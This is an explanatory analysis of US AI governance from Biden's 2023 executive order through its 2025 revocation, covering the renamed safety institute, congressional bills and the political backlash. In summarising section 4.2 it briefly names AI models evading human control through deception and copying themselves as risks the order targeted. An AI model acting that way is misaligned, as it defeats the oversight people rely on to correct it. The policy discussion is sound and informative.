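# Lessons AI safety advocates drew from the 2025 US policy reversal about making AI governance last

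## What was built in 2023 and 2024, and what the 2025 reversal undid

On 30 October 2023 President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which became the main US federal policy on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI). President Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. During the rest of 2025 Trump's officials rewrote or dropped much of what federal agencies had built under the order. People who wanted AI safety rules had to work out how to make a measure stay in force and keep its purpose, money and staff. Some concluded that the states should legislate first, others that Congress should write the federal testing institute into law. Others looked to national security, government purchasing or support in both parties. In June 2026, however, Trump signed his own order setting up voluntary government testing of advanced models for cyber risk.

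AI safety advocates are people and groups who push for policies to reduce severe harm from advanced AI, such as help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks or systems that escape human control. They work in nonprofits, universities, government and some of the AI companies, and they were never a unified group. Some seek allies in industry. Americans for Responsible Innovation partnered with a technology trade association to lead a coalition of more than 45 organizations that wanted Congress to authorize the testing institute, according to the nonprofit's explainer from the week of the revocation, *Trump’s Week One Actions on AI, What’s Affected, and What Comes Next*. Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon and Palantir all joined. Other advocates distrust those companies, and some called in 2023 for a pause in training the largest models. Advocates also disagree about how closely to work with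 civil-rights and labor groups, whose concerns about discrimination and job quality featured prominently in Biden's order.

### Who can undo what

An executive order is a president's written instruction to federal agencies. The next president, acting alone, can revoke it on the first day in office. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, also issues memos that bind agencies. Its director can replace a memo in weeks or months without a vote in Congress.

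Regulations take longer to repeal. An agency ordinarily publishes a draft, collects public comments and then issues a final rule with the force of law. To repeal the rule, the agency has to repeat those steps, which often takes a year or more, and opponents can sue. A draft that never became final has no such protection, and new presidents routinely freeze the drafts they inherit.

Officials can also leave a finished rule on the books and stop applying it. In January 2025 Biden's Commerce Department published the AI Diffusion Rule, which limited exports of advanced chips and of model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Companies had until 15 May to comply, but they never had to, because Under Secretary of Commerce Jeffery Kessler told his enforcement staff not to enforce the rule, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. The Trump administration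 struggled to settle on a successor. Freifeld (2026) reported for Reuters in March that it had withdrawn its latest planned rule on chip exports, probably because officials disagreed.

A statute needs a majority in both chambers of Congress and the president's signature, or two thirds of each chamber to override a veto. Most bills also need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate. Repeal requires the same steps, so it can take years or never happen, although Congress can cut off a program's funding much sooner through the annual budget.

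A president cannot revoke a state law by executive order, and neither of the AI orders Trump signed in January 2025 dealt with state law. The state's own legislature can repeal the law, normally with the governor's signature, and a court can strike it down. Congress can also override it with a federal law, which is known as preemption.

The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reported that, as of June 2025, Congress had still enacted no law giving broad authority to regulate the development or use of AI. Without such a law, the Biden administration relied on executive orders, memos and draft rules, most of which a successor could undo quickly.

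### What Biden's order contained

*Executive Order 14110* (2023) fills 36 pages of the Federal Register. *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, puts the number of requirements for agencies at more than 100. Very little of the order bound private companies directly. The provision that mattered most to AI developers was section 4.2, in which Biden used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defense.

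Section 4.2 gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models". The definition covered general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security. The order gave three examples: making it much easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; automating powerful cyberattacks; and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if it had safeguards to stop users from exploiting these capabilities.

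Each company had to tell the government what it was training or planning to train, how it protected that work from intruders, who held the model's weights, and how those weights were secured. It also had to report the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws. Until the government issued guidance on red-teaming, the reports had to include the results of any tests the company had already run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, attempts to influence events, and the model's ability to copy itself.

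Because "serious risk" is hard to measure in advance, the order used computing power as a stand-in until Commerce could write better criteria. The reporting requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters also had to report if the machines were in one data center, had fast links between them, and could in theory perform 10^20 operations a second. Running at that speed, a cluster would reach the 10^26 threshold in about eleven and a half days.

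In September 2024, Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule to require these reports regularly. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, the Biden administration left office without publishing a final version, and some Republicans in Congress had already called the use of the Defense Production Act a misapplication of the law. Commerce also proposed a companion rule in January 2024 that would have required US cloud providers to report foreign customers who trained large models on their machines, but never finalized it. The parts of the order that would have affected companies most directly were therefore still drafts when Trump took office.

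Most of the other safety provisions assigned agencies tasks with deadlines. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurements and technical standards, had 270 days to write guidelines for secure development and red-teaming. The Energy Department had the same deadline to plan tools for testing whether models could produce nuclear, biological or chemical threats. Agencies that oversee critical infrastructure had to assess the risks of AI in their sectors every year, and the Secretary of Homeland Security had to set up an advisory board on AI safety and security.

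Biden's order gave civil rights and labor their own sections. The Attorney General had a year to report on AI in criminal justice, including sentencing, parole and predictive policing. Housing officials had to issue guidance on tenant-screening software, and the Labor Department had to advise federal contractors on discrimination in AI hiring systems. The department also had to publish principles for employers on job losses, workplace surveillance and pay, and to make clear that employers who monitor staff with AI must still pay them for all hours worked. An advocate concerned only with catastrophic risk would have found a few pages of the order essential but much of the rest irrelevant.

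OMB set the rules for the government's own use of AI. Its March 2024 memo, M-24-10, set out how agencies should manage the risks of the AI they used, with extra restrictions on systems that could affect people's rights or safety. A second memo that September, M-24-18, covered buying AI.

### The institute that the order did not create

Two days after Biden signed the order, the Commerce Department announced the US AI Safety Institute, a new body to test the most advanced models. According to the announcement, *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), the institute would support the tasks that the order had given the department. Americans for Responsible Innovation pointed out that Commerce had created the institute inside NIST under powers the department had long held, so legally it was not a product of the order, though many people came to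 think of it as one.

Those powers come from Congress. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that had called for a pause in 2023, profiles the agency in *National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST)*. Its list of NIST's authorities begins with section 272 of title 15 of the US Code, which covers the agency's general functions. Congress also gave the new institute $10 million for fiscal 2024, according to *NIST Launches AI Safety Institute* by the Insights Association, a market-research trade group.

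This origin meant that revoking the order would not close the institute, but also that the institute had no statute of its own. A new Commerce Secretary could therefore rename it, change its work or shut it down without asking Congress. The institute was also small, with about 30 staff in January 2025 according to Bloomberg Law's *Role of AI Safety Institute Uncertain After Trump Repeals EO* (2025).

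### The reversal, January to July 2025

Trump revoked the 2023 AI order as part of a bulk cancellation. The White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025) opens with an attack on diversity programs, border policy and "climate extremism", then lists the measures to be revoked, which Trump later totaled at 78 in the Federal Register's *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). The AI order is item 59, between an order on Covid-19 vaccination of federal workers and one on sanctions over violence in the West Bank. The order's opening remarks do not mention AI, so the text gives no specific reason for ending the AI order, although Republicans had campaigned against it. On the same day, Trump froze unfinished regulations across the government, which stopped both of Commerce's draft reporting rules.

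Trump gave his reasons three days later in a replacement order, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). He made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and called for AI systems free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". He gave his advisers 180 days to write an action plan and OMB 60 days to revise its two memos. He also told officials to review everything agencies had done under the 2023 order and to suspend, revise or rescind anything that hindered the new policy.

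That review mattered because revoking an order does not by itself cancel the work agencies have done under it. Brookings' *New OMB Memos Signal Continuity in Federal AI Policy* describes the first order as ending Biden's policy and the second as dealing with what agencies had built on it. The division was not quite that clean, because Trump had already ordered a general review of such actions on 20 January. Americans for Responsible Innovation judged the immediate effect to be limited. It expected finished documents to survive and career staff to start no new work until the new leadership had decided what to keep.

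On 11 February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told an AI summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety (transcript in Roll Call, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, 2025). He said that American AI would remain the world's standard, that excessive regulation could kill the industry, that AI must stay free of ideological bias, and that policy would favor workers. "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety," he added. He also warned that when a dominant company asks for safety regulation, governments should ask who would benefit.

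The United States then stayed out of a joint statement that more than 60 nations signed, the Associated Press (2025) reported. But Hodges (2025), in *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*, quoted Vance as saying that his approach did not mean "all concerns about safety go out the window". Vance's speech had no legal force, and several later decisions were milder than the decision to stay out of the statement.

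The more immediate danger for the institute was losing its staff. On 20 February, Fortune (2025) described it as "effectively done for" after reports that the administration was about to dismiss as many as 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees. The institute survived, and so did much of the OMB guidance. In April, OMB replaced M-24-10 with M-25-21, and M-24-18 with M-25-22. In the White House (2025) announcement, an official blamed "unnecessary bureaucracy" for the government's slow adoption of AI. The new memos kept risk management for "high-impact" uses but, according to the law firm Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies*, let agencies waive requirements when they could justify it. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, also found that the memos had elements similar to Biden's guidance but were more flexible and left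 more to each agency.

On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed in the name of national security. The duties listed in the statement departed less from the institute's earlier work than his rhetoric did. CAISI would stay inside NIST, sign voluntary agreements with developers and test models for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons".

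Other duties changed. In 2023 Commerce wanted the institute to develop standards for authenticating AI-generated content and to align its work with similar institutes in allied countries. The 2025 list omitted content authentication and added assessments of adversaries' AI systems. It also made CAISI responsible for guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.

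Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed the outcome as the "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" in a statement that MacKenzie published in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. That was a fair description of the testing work in June 2025. It fits less well with the focus areas that NIST (2026) presented the following March, which began with spreading AI through the US economy and included tracking competition with China. The list mentioned secure deployment but did not use the word "safety". CAISI still had no statute of its own, though MeriTalk reported that Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, planned a bill to write it into law.

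In July 2025, the month the White House published its action plan, GAO counted 94 AI requirements in force across the government. They came from five statutes, six executive orders and three guidance documents. Biden had signed three of the five statutes, all in 2022. None of the six orders was his, and two dated from Trump's first term. Legal form is probably only part of the reason the statutes survived. They mostly concern research, staff training and agencies' own use of AI, so the new administration had little reason to seek their repeal.

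The table sorts the main measures by legal form.

| Measure | Legal form | Outcome in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| The 2023 order | Executive order | Revoked on 20 January |
| Reports on large models, computing clusters and foreign cloud customers | Draft regulations | Frozen on 20 January, never final |
| AI Diffusion Rule | Published regulation | Unenforced from May |
| OMB memos on using and buying AI | Agency memos | Rewritten in April, with more room for waivers |
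| AI Safety Institute | Body within NIST, under existing Commerce powers | Kept; renamed CAISI in June, with changed duties |
| Federal AI laws of 2020 and 2022 | Statutes | Kept |

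## The cases for and against governing AI by executive order

Biden's order lasted 448 days, while the federal AI laws of 2020 and 2022 stayed in force. Some AI safety advocates, including people who wanted much stricter rules than the order contained, concluded from this that advocates should have spent 2023 lobbying Congress instead of the White House. Others still think the order was the best step open to anyone at the time.

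### The case against

One critic of governing by executive order was Jason Green-Lowe, who worked at the Center for AI Policy, a Washington group that had written its own model AI safety law. His *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now* (2025) urged people working on AI governance to move money and staff from research into lobbying. He advised advocates to "insist that the bills you endorse have co-sponsors from both parties", to check open letters for insults to either party before signing, and to hire from whichever party was missing in their own office. In the discussion under the post, he complained that the movement had ignored his rule about co-sponsors between 2022 and 2024, and he gave the 2023 executive order as an example.

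Green-Lowe argued that an executive order is by definition not bipartisan, however technical its contents, because a president signs it alone. He thought advocates who would need Republican votes later should first have found some Republicans willing to endorse the policy in public. In his view, going to the White House also lost them goodwill. Members of Congress who decline to act have made a decision, he wrote, and trying to get around it will backfire "quickly and predictably".

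Green-Lowe thought the order offered little to make up for that drawback. It would have required companies to report red-teaming results, but a company could report that its model looked dangerous and then release it anyway. Preventing the release would have required further rules, which acting without Congress made harder to pass. He said he could not see how the order's supporters expected to get from reporting requirements to rules that could block a release.

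The order looked small to him next to his own proposals. He wanted developers to check with at least one other party, such as an auditor, an insurer or a regulator, before deploying a billion-dollar model. He estimated that his organization's policies would cost the industry about $1 billion a year and the government $60 million.

The weakest part of the case against the order is the claim that it made later laws harder to pass. If it did not, a small reduction in risk was still worth having. Green-Lowe's own account of Republicans suggests the damage was limited. He attributed their opposition mostly to a general dislike of regulation and a wish to reject everything Biden had done. He said the Republican staffers he met in 2025 were not hostile to reducing catastrophic risk and were waiting to hear the Trump administration's position.

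Green-Lowe's premise about partisanship is also too strong. In July 2023 the Senate voted 91 to 6 to require companies to notify the Treasury of certain foreign investments involving AI, and the next month Biden issued an order restricting such investments in "countries of concern", according to Covington's *U.S. Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2023). Senators of both parties had therefore backed the idea before Biden signed the order. No comparable vote preceded the AI order, so Green-Lowe's complaint still applies to it.

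Most of the post also argues against waiting. Green-Lowe wrote that imperfect rules protect people for as long as they last, and that advocates will face opposition even if they wait. He defended the attempt to pass SB 1047, a California bill on safety testing that the governor vetoed in 2024. A supporter of Biden's order could make all of these arguments for it. The difference seems to be that California's legislators voted on SB 1047, whereas Congress did not vote on Biden's order.

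Conservative and libertarian critics separately objected that Biden lacked the legal power to issue part of the order. At a U.S. House hearing, one lawmaker said that Congress had "wisely" not authorized special regulation of AI and that Biden had imposed it anyway. Chilson (2024), in *Chilson Testimony*, made a more careful argument to the House Oversight Committee. He accepted that a president may gather information and urge agencies to use their existing powers. He thought the order had its strongest legal basis where it dealt with the government's own use of AI, but he objected to section 4.2's use of the Defense Production Act.

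The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, later supported that objection with the law's text and history, arguing that earlier presidents had used the law for tangible problems of supply and production. This legal objection would apply even if both parties had liked the policy. The rules for agencies' own use of AI, which Chilson considered the soundest part, fared relatively well in 2025.

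Events in 2026 added the practical objection that an order can fail before anyone signs it. In May the White House invited the heads of five AI companies to watch Trump sign an order the following afternoon. The draft disclaimed any mandatory authority over the industry, yet Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) wrote in *AI Governance by Phone Call* that it "still couldn't survive a few last-minute calls". Trump signed a version of the order on 2 June.

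### The case for

A reader countered Green-Lowe in the same discussion, writing that many people believed Congress would do nothing significant soon, which made executive action appealing to anyone who thought time was running out. Green-Lowe shared much of this outlook. His post describes "enormous time pressure", and he replied that his organization's main strategy had been to have a bill ready for Congress to pick up in a crisis. He had not been especially optimistic that Congress would pass it sooner. The reader was fairly optimistic about that plan, "as long as there's time".

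The reader then disputed the claim that the order would have achieved little, arguing that having to report bad results gives a company a strong reason to improve them, even if no further rules follow. The reader added that the order had drawn attention to the companies' safety evaluations and made it possible for politicians to seriously discuss regulating the training of models as well as their release. Green-Lowe did not answer these points directly. He said he could go on debating the order's pros and cons, but his real point was that working with both parties does no harm.

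The argument about incentives is plausible, but it depends on who reads the reports. Companies were to send them to the Commerce Department, not to the public, so the pressure would have come from officials who might ask questions or seek new powers. Until the government issued guidance on red-teaming, a company that tested less would have had less to disclose.

Ben Buchanan, Biden's special adviser on AI, defended the reporting rule on different grounds in ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, an interview recorded in late 2025. He said a core purpose of government is to manage unlikely but severe risks that affect everyone and that nobody else has an incentive to address, such as bioterrorism and cyberattacks. He called requiring companies to hand over their safety test results "robustly good" and said complying took little work, citing one chief executive's estimate of about one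 employee-day a year. He said the administration had set up the AI Safety Institute partly because companies wanted help with biological risks, which the government knew more about than they did.

The estimate of one employee-day is secondhand, and Buchanan disclosed that he now advises Anthropic and other AI companies. The estimate still matters to the dispute, because a rule that requires so little work does not have to prevent much harm to be worthwhile. Green-Lowe would presumably answer that the real damage was political. Buchanan also said that the administration had concentrated on national security and safety, and that he would hesitate to go much further. That description fits section 4.2, but not the order's sections on civil rights and labor.

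Looking back, Buchanan regretted moving too cautiously more than moving too fast. Most of his examples concerned limits on selling chips to China, which the administration also imposed without a new law. He would have restricted chipmaking equipment and high-bandwidth memory earlier, and given the enforcement staff more resources. He said the export controls had "stuck" despite lobbying by Nvidia and other large companies, and that a bipartisan consensus was forming around them. If he is right, executive action can outlast a change of president when the other party wants the same thing. He was less sure about a national security memorandum on AI that Biden signed in October 2024. The officials who wrote it had left office by January, and he did not know what had become of it.

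The technology outlet Pirate Wires was less sympathetic about the same years. It summed up Biden's approach as "cautious about cautiously proceeding with caution" and complained that his staff put safety first and were slow to make policy on American leadership. Buchanan's timeline doesn't fit that complaint well, since he and his colleagues spent 2021 and 2022 on the chip controls, before ChatGPT existed and a year or more before the AI order.

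When Biden signed the order, several supporters treated it as a beginning. In Brookings' *Will the White House AI Executive Order deliver on its promises*, the economist Anton Korinek, who had earlier called for regulation of frontier models, wrote that he would "sleep a little better tonight", though much remained to be done. Chinasa Okolo called the order a promising step toward formal legislation. Mark MacCarthy was more critical because he found mostly voluntary measures outside national security and thought Biden had missed an opportunity to tell Congress which new powers agencies needed. His complaint suggests a middle course between the two camps, in which the president issues the order and asks Congress for the missing laws at the same time.

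Trump's return to executive action supports the argument about speed, because the administration moved faster than Congress could have. The June 2026 order set up voluntary testing of new models before release. Transformer's *Trump's AI executive order was inevitable* contrasted the order with Vance's dismissal of safety in Paris. Within weeks, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), the administration had withdrawn public access to Anthropic's model Fable over security fears, and OpenAI appeared to be limiting GPT-5.6 to a few US companies at the government's request.

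The same events also support the critics. The Foundation for American Innovation post called the result a de facto licensing regime, although the order described the program as voluntary. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026) noted that Republicans and industry had seen Biden's mandatory reporting as overreach, yet companies now faced significant pressure to cooperate with Trump, who had not invoked the Defense Production Act. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the negotiations over GPT-5.6 "very productive". Such pressure can stop a release, which the 2023 reporting rule could not, but it lasts only as long as officials choose to apply it.

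### Where the two cases part

Much of the disagreement depends on two questions of fact. One is whether the order itself turned Republicans against AI safety rules. If they would have opposed such rules anyway, the order did little of the main harm Green-Lowe attributes to it. The other is whether the order left behind working habits, trained staff or testing methods. If it left nothing, its defenders have to justify it by what it achieved in less than 15 months.

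The case for the order also depends on whether advocates could have had a law instead. If Congress was close to passing one in 2023, the order was a poor substitute, but if Congress was nowhere near, the alternative was a long wait with no federal policy on the most capable models.

### What Congress was prepared to pass

Covington's survey of Congress, dated 20 October 2023, shows high interest in AI that Biden's order can hardly have affected, since he signed it ten days later. Committees had held nearly three dozen hearings on AI that year, and members had introduced more than 30 bills focused on it, many with sponsors from both parties. Senators Ed Markey, a Democrat, and Ted Budd, a Republican, wanted the health department to assess how AI could contribute to biological threats, which was also one of the order's concerns.

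Lawmakers did not agree, however, on what a comprehensive law should contain or how Congress should write it. Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer, a Democrat, was working on broad principles with one other Democrat and two Republicans. He had begun a series of closed-door forums to educate senators, and he expected to draft legislation within a few months. Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, wanted an independent body to license developers of "sophisticated general purpose AI models", and promised a bill by the end of the year. In the House, members of both parties proposed a 20-person commission that would have delivered its final report a year after its members took their seats.

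Other observers that autumn also saw interest in Congress but no shared plan. R Street Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Legislative Outlook* (2023) listed AI's breadth and complexity among the obstacles to legislation, because Congress would need time to learn the subject. IDDP's *Federal Legislative Proposals Pertaining to Generative AI* (2023), a survey from George Washington University, described the bills as a "scattered approach".

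The Congressional Research Service reported that Schumer's group held nine forums and in May 2024 published a roadmap of areas where it saw consensus. House leaders set up a 24-member task force in February 2024. The task force published its report in December, after the election, with 89 recommendations and advice to proceed incrementally. Neither effort produced a comprehensive law.

Narrower bills got further. The Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act, the one closest to the advocates' aims, would have written the AI Safety Institute into law. Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, introduced it on 18 April 2024 with the Republicans Todd Young and Marsha Blackburn among her co-sponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Senate committee passes bipartisan AI bill supported by Blackburn, Young* (2024). The institute's standards would have been voluntary, so the bill would not have replaced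 the order's reporting requirement. Transformer's *Senate Commerce Committee advances* reported that OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft endorsed the bill.

The Commerce Committee dropped the bill from a meeting in May, according to DLA Piper's *Major AI legislation advances in Senate* (2024), and approved it on 31 July. It passed by voice vote, according to Senate Commerce Committee's *Executive Session* (2024), while the CREATE AI Act, which would have given researchers shared computing power and data, passed by 19 votes to 7. The committee also approved a bill from the Republican John Thune on transparency and accountability for the highest-impact uses of AI. Thune said in Office of Senator John Thune's *Thune Applauds Passage of Bipartisan AI Bill in Senate Commerce Committee* (2024) that he wanted "basic rules of the road" that would also "limit government intervention". Green-Lowe's organization,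 the Center for AI Policy, praised all three bills in *Four Bills Advance to Ensure Commonsense AI Governance and Innovation* (2024).

| Proposal | Leading sponsors | Main content | Furthest point by the end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schumer group's framework | Schumer and Heinrich (D); Rounds and Young (R) | Principles for a comprehensive law | Roadmap, May 2024 |
| Blumenthal–Hawley framework | Blumenthal (D); Hawley (R) | Licensing of advanced models | Published framework, September 2023 |
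| National AI Commission Act | Lieu and Eshoo (D); Buck (R) | Commission to recommend rules | Introduced in the House, June 2023 |
| CREATE AI Act | Heinrich and Booker (D); Young and Rounds (R) | Shared resources for AI research | Senate committee approval, July 2024 |
| Future of AI Innovation Act | Cantwell (D); Young and Blackburn (R) | Statute for the AI Safety Institute | Senate committee approval, July 2024 |

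All of the bills had little time left, because the committee voted just before the August recess of an election year. In *Senate Commerce Committee Advances 10 AI Bills* (2024), Mintz judged passage unlikely in that Congress and thought Schumer probably hoped to attach AI provisions to the spending or defense legislation that Congress must pass at the end of each year. That route was realistic. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress had enacted fewer than 30 of the hundreds of bills since 2017 that mention AI, and nearly half of those were provisions inside appropriations or defense laws. The institute's bill did not become law.

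Party conflict was a problem too. FGS Global's *AI Policy Newsletter* (2024) reported that Senator Ted Cruz, the committee's senior Republican, said he would oppose the bills on the Senate floor unless their sponsors changed them, because he saw regulatory overreach in the drafts. In the same week, another Senate committee approved a bill on how the government buys AI, but only on a party-line vote, according to JD Supra (2024). By December, the Michigan public radio station WKAR (2024) reported that rules for AI companies would require Congress to act, and that Congress was still moving "at a Washington pace".

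A binding law on the most capable models was therefore out of reach in October 2023, and very probably in 2024 as well. Bipartisan sponsorship was not enough to get a bill passed, since every proposal in the table had it. A modest law for the testing institute had a much better chance, and might have passed with an earlier start or a place in the year-end legislation. However, it would not have required companies to report anything.

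This doesn't refute Green-Lowe's objection, because he never expected Congress to act quickly. But his objection depends on the claim that the order made later laws harder to pass, and the evidence from 2024 is mixed. Young and Blackburn put their names to the institute's bill almost six months after Biden signed the order, so some Republicans were still willing to support legislation on the subject. But the committee also adopted several of Cruz's amendments, as Transformer reported. One would have barred federal agencies from saying that AI systems should be "designed in an equitable way", an idea close to the civil-rights sections of Biden's order.

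## Whether Executive Order 14110 provoked the backlash that undid it

Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the free-market think tank R Street Institute, believed that Biden's order had created much of the opposition to it. He called it unsurprising that the Republican Party promised to repeal the order in its July 2024 platform. He said in Defense One's *Trump pledges to ax Biden’s AI-safety order* that Biden's decision to act alone had "quickly politicized this issue and derailed the bipartisan momentum for legislative action". He thought the White House should have worked with Congress first.

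Thierer disliked much of the order's content, but his claim supports the complaint of Green-Lowe, who wanted stricter rules. If they are right, advocates should avoid executive action on AI until some politicians from the other party endorse it. But following that advice would not have saved this order if Republicans would have revoked any AI order Biden signed.

Several facts fit Thierer's account. Defense One reported that in an Ipsos poll in the fall of 2023, more than 70% of Democrats and of Republicans supported many of the order's initiatives, such as standards and tests for safe AI. Members of both parties were drafting AI bills, but the White House had decided to act alone. Its science director, Arati Prabhakar, said in September 2023 that her colleagues were already working on an executive order, and The Washington Times (2023) reported that they planned new rules whatever Congress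 did. Biden signed the order on 30 October, and Trump promised to cancel it 33 days later. On this reading, Biden's decision to act without Congress turned an idea with support in both parties into a Democratic one.

### What the critics attacked

At a rally in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, on 2 December 2023, Trump promised to cancel the order and, on his first day back in office, forbid the use of AI "to censor the speech of American citizens", according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump vows to cancel Biden executive order on AI*. He was objecting to Biden's Homeland Security Secretary, Alejandro Mayorkas, who he claimed had just admitted to "weaponizing" AI against Americans for their political speech, according to the fuller account in The Post Millennial's *Trump vows to protect free speech by revoking Biden’s executive order*. The order had little to do with this complaint. Defense One pointed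 out that it did not deal with social media moderation, apart from a push for watermarks and standards for AI-generated content.

The objections changed in January 2024, as the reporting requirement began to take effect. The Washington Times (2024) reported on New Year's Day that AI companies were starting to grumble about having to share test results. *Biden’s AI Executive Order Achieves First Major Milestones (AI EO January Update)* (2024), from Mintz, reports that the administration had made its formal determination on safety test results under the Defense Production Act by the end of the month. Conservative groups focused their objections on that law. The foundation arm of the Koch-linked group Americans for Prosperity pressed the administration to disclose the authority it was relying on. Its analyst Thomas Kimbrell argued that emergency powers should be temporary and that nobody could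 tell where this use of them would end.

On 2 February the attorneys general of 20 states wrote to the Commerce Secretary. According to the Utah Attorney General, who led the effort, they argued that the Defense Production Act lets a president order production for the military but not supervise the development of a technology. They also warned, in a passage that Fox News quoted, that officials could use control over AI for "censoring responses in the name of combatting 'disinformation'".

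Both complaints came up again on 21 March at a House subcommittee hearing, published as *White House Overreach on AI* (House Oversight Committee, 2024). The subcommittee's Republican chair, Nancy Mace, called the use of the Defense Production Act "quite frankly, illegal". She asked whether the Commerce Department could protect companies' secrets when hackers had broken into its secretary's email, and whether anyone should trust the government to decide what counts as disinformation. Another Republican, William Timmons, doubted that the American people had any idea what the threshold of 10^26 operations meant. Thierer also testified, and objected to the order's legal basis and its language on algorithmic discrimination.

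The hearing was less one-sided than its title suggested. Mace said she was glad the order strengthened the government's AI workforce and its ability to hire private AI suppliers. Gerald Connolly, the senior Democrat, quoted praise for the order from witnesses Republicans had chosen for an earlier hearing. One of them had called the order and the draft OMB memo "a big first step".

The platform that Republicans adopted on 8 July gave much less detail. In it, they promised to repeal the order, which they called dangerous and a burden on innovation that "imposes Radical Leftwing ideas on the development of this technology". They promised AI development based on free speech and "human flourishing" instead. The party gave Defense One no further explanation. Eight days later, the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz endorsed Trump on their podcast. Horowitz read the repeal promise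 aloud and said, "That sounds like a good plan to me", according to Fortune.

| Date | Critics | Main objections |
|---|---|---|
| 2 December 2023 | Trump in Iowa | Alleged government censorship using AI |
| 14 December 2023 | Horowitz | Rules based on computing power; influence of large companies |
| 2 February 2024 | Attorneys general of 20 states | Defense Production Act; bypassing Congress; political bias |
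| 21 March 2024 | House Republicans and their witnesses | Defense Production Act; security of company data; disinformation; breadth |
| 8 July 2024 | Republican platform | Harm to innovation; "Radical Leftwing ideas" |
| 16 July 2024 | Andreessen and Horowitz | Rules based on computing power; advantage to large companies; competition with China |

Lawyers and legislators did most of the arguing about the Defense Production Act. The promises to revoke the order came in Trump's reported remarks in Iowa and a passage in the platform, neither of which mentions that law or the computing threshold.

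### Whether the Defense Production Act could support the order

The Defense Production Act lets a president require manufacturers to fill government contracts first, pay for extra production capacity, and collect information from companies. In *Government Overreach in the Presidential Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*, Chilson (2024) noted that Biden had not named the provision he was using. Section 705, which covers information, seemed the most relevant, but officials normally use it to survey whether industry can supply what the military needs. Chilson argued that AI was not in short supply, that Biden had identified no emergency, and that the order's reporting requirement had no end date. When a congressman asked at the hearing what goods the order told companies to produce, Chilson said they had to produce documents full of sensitive commercial and cybersecurity information.

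Mehra (2025) examined the wording of the Defense Production Act in the Mercatus Center brief *Executive Orders on AI*. The act lets a president demand information "necessary or appropriate" for administering it, so the demand has to serve "national defense" as Congress defined it. Her examples of the act's traditional use included responses to shortages of oil, rare earth minerals and ventilators. She thought a court might also have applied the major questions doctrine, under which judges hesitate to read a broadly worded statute as granting powers of great economic or political significance.

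No court ruled on the question, but the order's defenders could reasonably reply that the definition of national defense Mehra quoted includes homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure, and that section 4.2 covered models that could help with weapons or cyberattacks. Mehra wrote that the requirements rested on vague concerns about ethics, transparency and bias, but the passages she quoted to show this come from the order's opening statements of purpose. Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution, the Democrats' witness at the hearing, argued that Biden had used the law because Congress had not acted and that new legislation would remove the problem.

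Politicians' views of the Defense Production Act tend to depend on who is using it. *One Year Into Biden's AI Order* (Wang, 2024) recalled that Republicans accused President Obama of misusing it for energy policy in 2012, and that Democrats attacked Trump in 2020 for using it to address meat shortages during the pandemic. This makes it hard to know how many of the order's critics would have objected to the same legal argument from a Republican president. Mehra is an exception, since she also faulted Trump's use of the law for meat plants.

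### Other explanations for the revocation

Trump may instead have revoked the order because new presidents routinely reverse their predecessors' policies. Of the 78 actions he revoked on 20 January 2025, 12 only set out who would run an agency if its leaders were unavailable. If he was willing to revoke those, he did not need much provocation to revoke a major Biden policy as well. But the revocations were somewhat selective. Trump did not revoke Biden's national security memorandum on AI that day, and instead told his national security adviser to review all such memoranda within 45 days. He also left in place an order on AI infrastructure that Biden had signed six days earlier. Routine reversal also cannot explain why Trump had singled out the AI order more than a year before taking office.

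Wealthy technology investors are another possible cause. Horowitz (2023) announced in *Politics and the Future* on 14 December 2023 that his firm, Andreessen Horowitz, would fund political candidates for the first time. He opposed "regulating math, FLOPs, methods of R&D". He did not name the order, but he probably had it in mind, because its threshold was a count of FLOPs, or arithmetic operations. According to Axios' *AI startups and academics get louder in DC* (2024), he told a reporter in February 2024 that parts of the order were "stunningly obviously regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve established companies. One of his examples was the treatment of open-source software, which anyone can download and modify.

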